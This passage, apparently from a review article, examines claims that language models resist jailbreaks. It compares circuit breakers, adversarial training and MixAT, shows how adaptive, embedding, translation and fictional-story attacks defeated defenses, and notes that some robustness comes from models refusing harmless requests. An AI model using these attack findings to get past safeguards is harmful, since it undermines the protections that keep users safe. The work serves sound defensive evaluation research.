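Chen and colleagues could in principle certify the answers directly, by letting $f$ be 1 when a judge considers the model's answer safe. But the tiny threshold would then be useless. With masking at $\beta = 0.1$, even if a model's answers to noisy copies of a request were always safe, the certificate would guarantee only that at least 1 percent of them remain safe after two tokens are changed.

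SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses, has a guarantee about the model's answers. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) explains that this guarantee assumes an attack always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. In experiments with GCG and PAIR, however, attack success rates fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper therefore allows a small probability that an attack still succeeds after $k$ or more changes, and estimates this probability from those experiments. The resulting guarantee holds for attacks as fragile as those tested, so it may not cover an attacker who looks for prompts that still work after character changes.

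## Robustness claims examined premise by premise

A robustness claim usually combines a test result with an assumption about what the test covers, and the assumption often goes unstated. The table lists five common arguments:

| What researchers found | What they assume | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding attacks fail. | Embedding attacks include every token attack. | Token attacks fail. |
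| After training, the model withstands small changes to its input vectors. | Token attacks work like small changes to input vectors. | The model withstands token attacks. |
| Embedding attacks succeed. | Some text can do whatever vectors can do. | A text jailbreak exists. |
| Successful vectors stop working after rounding. | Rounding would find a working text if there were one. | No text jailbreak exists. |
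| Known text attacks fail. | One of them would find a working text if there were one. | No text jailbreak exists. |

Four of these assumptions are false in general. The other, that embedding attacks include every token attack, can be true, but researchers who rely on it usually know only that one embedding attack failed.

### When embedding attacks fail

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trains models to stop when they start to produce something harmful. The training pushes a model's activations on harmful answers until they are at right angles to the original model's, and keeps its activations on harmless text close to the original. Under attack, such a model often starts a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text.

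In one test of circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues used an embedding attack that appended 20 free vectors to each harmful request. Circuit breakers lowered the attack's success rate from 92.1 to 15.7 percent on Mistral-7B and from 80.4 to 9.6 percent on Llama-3-8B. They call attacks of this kind "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities", although they also call the embedding attack unrealistically strong.

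The paper's own results show that the embedding attack's 15.7 percent success rate was not a worst case. On the same Mistral model, two attacks that write ordinary text succeeded more often, PAIR on 23.3 percent of requests and a version of TAP on 17.5 percent. PAIR rewrites the whole request, while the embedding attack kept the request unchanged and added 20 vectors, so some of PAIR's prompts were outside the set that the embedding attack searched. Gradient descent may also have missed more effective vectors inside that set.

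The original embedding attack had missed many jailbreaks. Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated it with a few changes. They used signed gradient descent, which moves every coordinate by the same amount at each step, however small its gradient is. They started from the embeddings of a text that asks the model to cooperate, instead of a row of x's. They also generated 20 responses per request instead of one.

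| Embedding attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also 20 responses per request | 100% | 100% |

The new optimizer and starting point reduced the search error. Using 20 responses per request changed what the success rate measures, because an attack now failed only if all 20 were harmless. If each response had a 51.7 percent chance of being harmful, independently of the others, fewer than one request in a million would get 20 harmless responses. If the attack had always worked on half of the requests and never on the rest, the extra responses would not have raised the success rate. The 100 percent success rate therefore suggests that the attack had some chance of working on every request.

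More responses also give the judge more chances to record a false success. In the undated preprint *Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*, Nafis reran both versions of the attack on the Mistral model and got success rates of 18.3 percent for the original and 52.8 percent for the stronger one. Nafis also checked 250 judgments of the stronger attack by hand and found that 16 percent were wrong. The preprint lists 20 responses per request but doesn't explain how they were combined. If Nafis averaged over them, the 52.8 percent is comparable to the 57.2 percent in the table, not the 100 percent.

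Schwinn and Geisler tested only embedding attacks and left text attacks for future work. Their result refutes the claim that the models resist embedding attacks, but the models might still have resisted users who could send only text. Zou and colleagues kept the figures of 15.7 and 9.6 percent in the version published in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings and did not cite the re-evaluation.

The models were also vulnerable to text, but only text attacks showed this. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) criticized the original tests for relying on a fixed opening and found moderate vulnerability when they aimed for other outputs. The judge-based attack by Geisler and colleagues, which also dropped the fixed opening, later reached a 50 percent success rate on the Llama model. In 2025, an attack that trains a language model to write jailbreaks reached 100 percent success against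 circuit breakers.

### When training uses small perturbations

Adversarial training with discrete attacks takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux and colleagues report that making one GCG suffix for training takes 2,570 passes through the model, while their continuous attack takes 20. The continuous attack adds a small perturbation to each token embedding of a harmful request and adjusts the perturbations to make a harmful answer more likely. Training then makes that answer less likely and a refusal more likely, and a third term in the loss preserves the model's ability to answer ordinary requests.

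Small perturbations don't cover suffixes or most token swaps, so the training objective doesn't guarantee robustness to text. Only experiments can show whether training produces it.

In experiments, much of the robustness gained from training on relaxed attacks carried over to real tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with up to 7 billion parameters and tested each on 40 harmful requests. GCG's success rate fell on all five, for example from 87.5 to 17.5 percent on Mistral-7B and from 70 to 5 percent on Gemma, even though none of the training examples contained a suffix. Fine-tuning Gemma with a variant of the method, without the perturbations, did not improve robustness, so the perturbations must have been responsible.

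Training was less effective against PAIR, whose success rate stayed at 40 percent on Phi-3 and fell only from 90 to 77.5 percent on Mistral. The variant, which compares the trained model's probabilities with those of the original, cut PAIR's success rate to 7.5 percent on Mistral and that of all three attacks to zero on Phi-3. But with only 40 requests, a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent.

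Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses that the continuous attack and GCG reached, and suggest continuous attacks as a reliable proxy. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a correlation of that size only if the correlation was calculated from four points. All the points are versions of Gemma, apparently trained with different perturbation limits. The result shows that stronger training raised both losses together in one model, which is useful when choosing a limit but is weak evidence about other models or attacks.

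They found a simpler weakness by chatting with their models. The models refused requests phrased as commands but answered polite ones, whether or not the requests were harmful. The training data consisted mostly of commands, and the models had partly learned to refuse based on grammatical form.

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues introduced in 2024, perturbs the activations in a model's hidden layers instead of its input vectors. These perturbations don't necessarily cover the states that successful jailbreaks produce.

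*MixAT* compares these methods and proposes a combination. The combined method uses persuasion techniques to paraphrase harmful requests, and adds continuous perturbations to the paraphrases in about half of the training batches and to the plain requests in the rest. The small balls stay the same size, but many now surround text that looks more like a jailbreak.

To evaluate the models, *MixAT* uses the at-least-one attack success rate, the share of requests on which any of the tested attacks works. Here are its results for Llama-3-8B on 40 requests:

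| Additional training | GCG | PAIR | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% |
| Continuous | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Latent, released model | 0.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Latent, retrained for the comparison | 17.5% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| Paraphrases without perturbations | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70.0% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15.0% |

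Continuous training removed most of the vulnerability to GCG but did not reduce vulnerability to PAIR, so an attacker who could choose among the attacks still succeeded almost as often. Training on paraphrases alone did roughly the opposite. MixAT, which combines the two, was much more robust than either. This also held on Zephyr-7B and on two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where MixAT's at-least-one rates were between 7.5 and 15 percent. The attacks also had to adapt to the model during training. When the researchers generated them all in advance on the original model, the at-least-one rate on Llama-3 doubled to 52.5 percent.

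The abstract of *MixAT* slightly overstates the difference between the new method and earlier defenses. It puts the rate at which at least one attack succeeds below 20 percent for MixAT and above 50 percent for earlier defenses, but the table shows 25 percent for MixAT on Llama-3 and 40 percent for the released latent model. The researchers could not reproduce the released model's robustness with its public code, so the weaker model they retrained may not be a fair test of latent training.

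Two evaluations using the same attack can rank two defenses in opposite orders. Xhonneux and colleagues state in their main text that PAIR succeeded on 10 percent of requests to their continuously trained Zephyr model and 40 percent of requests to R2D2, which was trained against GCG. *MixAT* tested the released versions of both and found 42.5 percent for the Zephyr model and 7.5 percent for R2D2. The papers may have used different models to write PAIR's prompts or allowed it different numbers of attempts.

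Some of the robustness also comes from refusing more in general. Llama-3 complied with 98 percent of a set of harmless requests that sound risky, but with 48.4 percent after continuous training and 40 percent after MixAT. Thompson and Sklar found that circuit breakers also raised refusals on another set of such prompts, from 4 to 38.5 percent. A model that refuses everything is perfectly robust, so an attack success rate means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

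### When embedding attacks succeed

An embedding attack can succeed however large the integrality gap is, so its success doesn't prove that a text jailbreak exists.

The conclusion is still often true, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. Researchers did find text jailbreaks for the circuit breaker models after the embedding attack had reached a 100 percent success rate. But they have found text jailbreaks for almost every model they have seriously attacked, so this was predictable without the embedding attack.

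Suppose we already think that there is a 90 percent chance that some text breaks a model on a given request. If embedding attacks always succeed when such a text exists, and succeed 95 percent of the time when it doesn't, then a success raises our estimate only to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.905.$$

A successful relaxed attack would be stronger evidence that real tokens can jailbreak a model if the attack usually failed on models that resist text attacks. Unconstrained vectors succeed on almost every model, which is one reason to limit the vectors to mixtures of tokens or to a normal length.

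In tests by Zou and colleagues on the ordinary Llama-3-8B, the embedding attack succeeded on 80.4 percent of requests, while GCG, the most successful attack on the prompt's text, succeeded on 44.5 percent. So for at least 35.9 percent of requests, the embedding attack succeeded but GCG didn't find a working suffix. We can't tell from these rates how many of those requests have a text jailbreak that GCG missed.

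Attackers who can run the model themselves or send it images don't need an attack that corresponds to real text. Zou and colleagues also attacked a model that reads images, using gradient descent to alter the pixels slightly. The attack succeeded on 91 percent of requests to the original model and 14.3 percent of requests to the version with circuit breakers. Each success is an input someone could actually send, apart from small rounding of the pixel values. But the 14.3 percent is only what one optimizer achieved, as was the 15.7 percent for embeddings.

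### When rounded vectors fail

Suppose that an embedding attack succeeds on every request, but none of the prompts works after researchers replace each vector with its nearest token. This would show that the weakness exists only in the space of vectors, and that text users are safe, only if rounding always found a working text when there was one. No published rounding scheme guarantees this for a language model, and vectors that work often lie next to text unrelated to the task.

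In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe as unreliable those attacks that compute gradients on embeddings and project the result back to tokens. They generally recommend searching in text directly. They attribute the difficulty to the enormous number of possible prompts and to the large, unpredictable effects of small changes in wording. Their own gradient attack did work well in one case, against RPO, a defense that adds an optimized safety prompt. It succeeded on 96 percent of requests, compared with 98 percent for an attack that works on text. Because such attacks are unreliable, their failure is very weak evidence that a model is robust, though their success can be strong evidence that it is vulnerable.

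This argument is most misleading for models trained against continuous attacks, because the training targets the same gradients that the attacks use. In *MixAT*, GCG, which also relies on these gradients, succeeded on 7.5 percent of requests against the continuously trained Llama-3, while PAIR, which uses ordinary-looking prompts, succeeded on 70 percent. A developer who ran only gradient-based attacks would have missed most of the requests on which PAIR succeeded.

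### When known text attacks fail

Testing with text avoids all the problems of relaxation. But even if a developer runs every published attack and none works, concluding that the model is robust assumes that the attacks would have found a working prompt if one existed.

Nasr and colleagues tested this assumption on 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, they picked the type of attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it to the defense and didn't limit its computation. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. Against one, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded 96 percent of the time. The most robust filter still let through 71 percent of attacks.

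More than 500 participants in an online competition attacked some of the same defenses. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favors the participants because it pools hundreds of people's attempts, but a popular chat service faces many more attackers than that.

Only two of the 12 defenses, circuit breakers and RPO, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. The benchmarks also differ across defenses, so Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defenses by their results. The results do show that an attack success rate can be near zero under known attacks but much higher under an attack designed for the defense. They conclude that experiments can't prove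 a defense robust; in a good evaluation, researchers try as hard as possible to break the defense and fail.

Opinions differ on how much such failures matter. Nasr and colleagues ask whether an attacker with ample resources can break a defense at all, and don't consider a defense secure just because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of processors. In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one view was that increasing the effort needed for each successful attack is already a strong result. Both positions are reasonable, because a defense that stops casual users may be worth having even if it doesn't stop an expert. But a claim that a defense makes attacks harder has to state how much effort a successful attack takes, and reporting that known attacks fail doesn't provide that information.

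### What a claim has to state

A reader can judge a robustness claim only if it states:

- which inputs the attacker could choose, including their length and whether the request itself could change;
- what the attacker could access, and whether they knew about the defense;
- which optimizer they used, on which objective, and with how much computation;
- how they turned vectors into text, if they did, and whether they tested the text as a user would send it;
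- who or what judged the answers;
- how many attempts and responses counted as one test.

Each of these can change the result a great deal. For instance, when Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search knowledge of one prompt injection defense, its success rate against that defense rose from 76 to 95 percent.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how an attack's success rate depends on the judge. They ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests each. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96 percent according to a list of refusal phrases, 62.7 percent according to a trained classifier, and 2.7 percent according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It ranked first among the eight attacks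 under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier was stricter than the language model on another attack, which wraps the request in a fictional story. That attack's success rate was zero according to the classifier and 37.3 percent according to the language model.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

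$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 with no attack. With one response per request, none of the judges found a success. With 100 responses per request, the language model judge counted 50 percent of the requests as successes and the phrase list counted all of them, partly because some responses were incoherent. A 50 percent success rate in 100 attempts corresponds to a success probability per response, $p$, of only about 0.7 percent, which a test with one response per request can easily miss.

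Unequal numbers of attempts can also reverse a comparison between attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially did 32 percentage points better than the one with the fictional story. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five responses, the rewriting attack did 50 points worse than the other. They also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

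*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* recommends that researchers report every version of an attack they tried, along with the best success rate, the average rate and the share of requests on which at least one version succeeded. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best of three prompt templates succeeded on 69 percent of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, 36 versions of an attack that writes requests in a code averaged 2.7 percent and the best reached 17 percent, but at least one version succeeded on 43 percent of requests. Some of the increase from 17 to 43 percent may come from making 36 attempts instead of one, and running the best version 36 times would show how much.

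The combined rate is the relevant one for an attacker who needs only one success, while the average is more informative about someone who copies one version of an attack from the internet and tries it once.

With these details, the original circuit breaker result for Llama-3 might read as follows. An attacker with full access to the model appended 20 free vectors to harmful requests from HarmBench and ran ordinary gradient descent for at most 500 steps toward a fixed opening. The attacker didn't round the vectors to real tokens and generated one response per request, and the HarmBench classifier judged 9.6 percent of the responses harmful. The re-evaluation refuted the broader claim that the model resists embedding attacks, but it doesn't contradict this narrower one, because it used a different optimizer, a different starting point and 20 responses per request.
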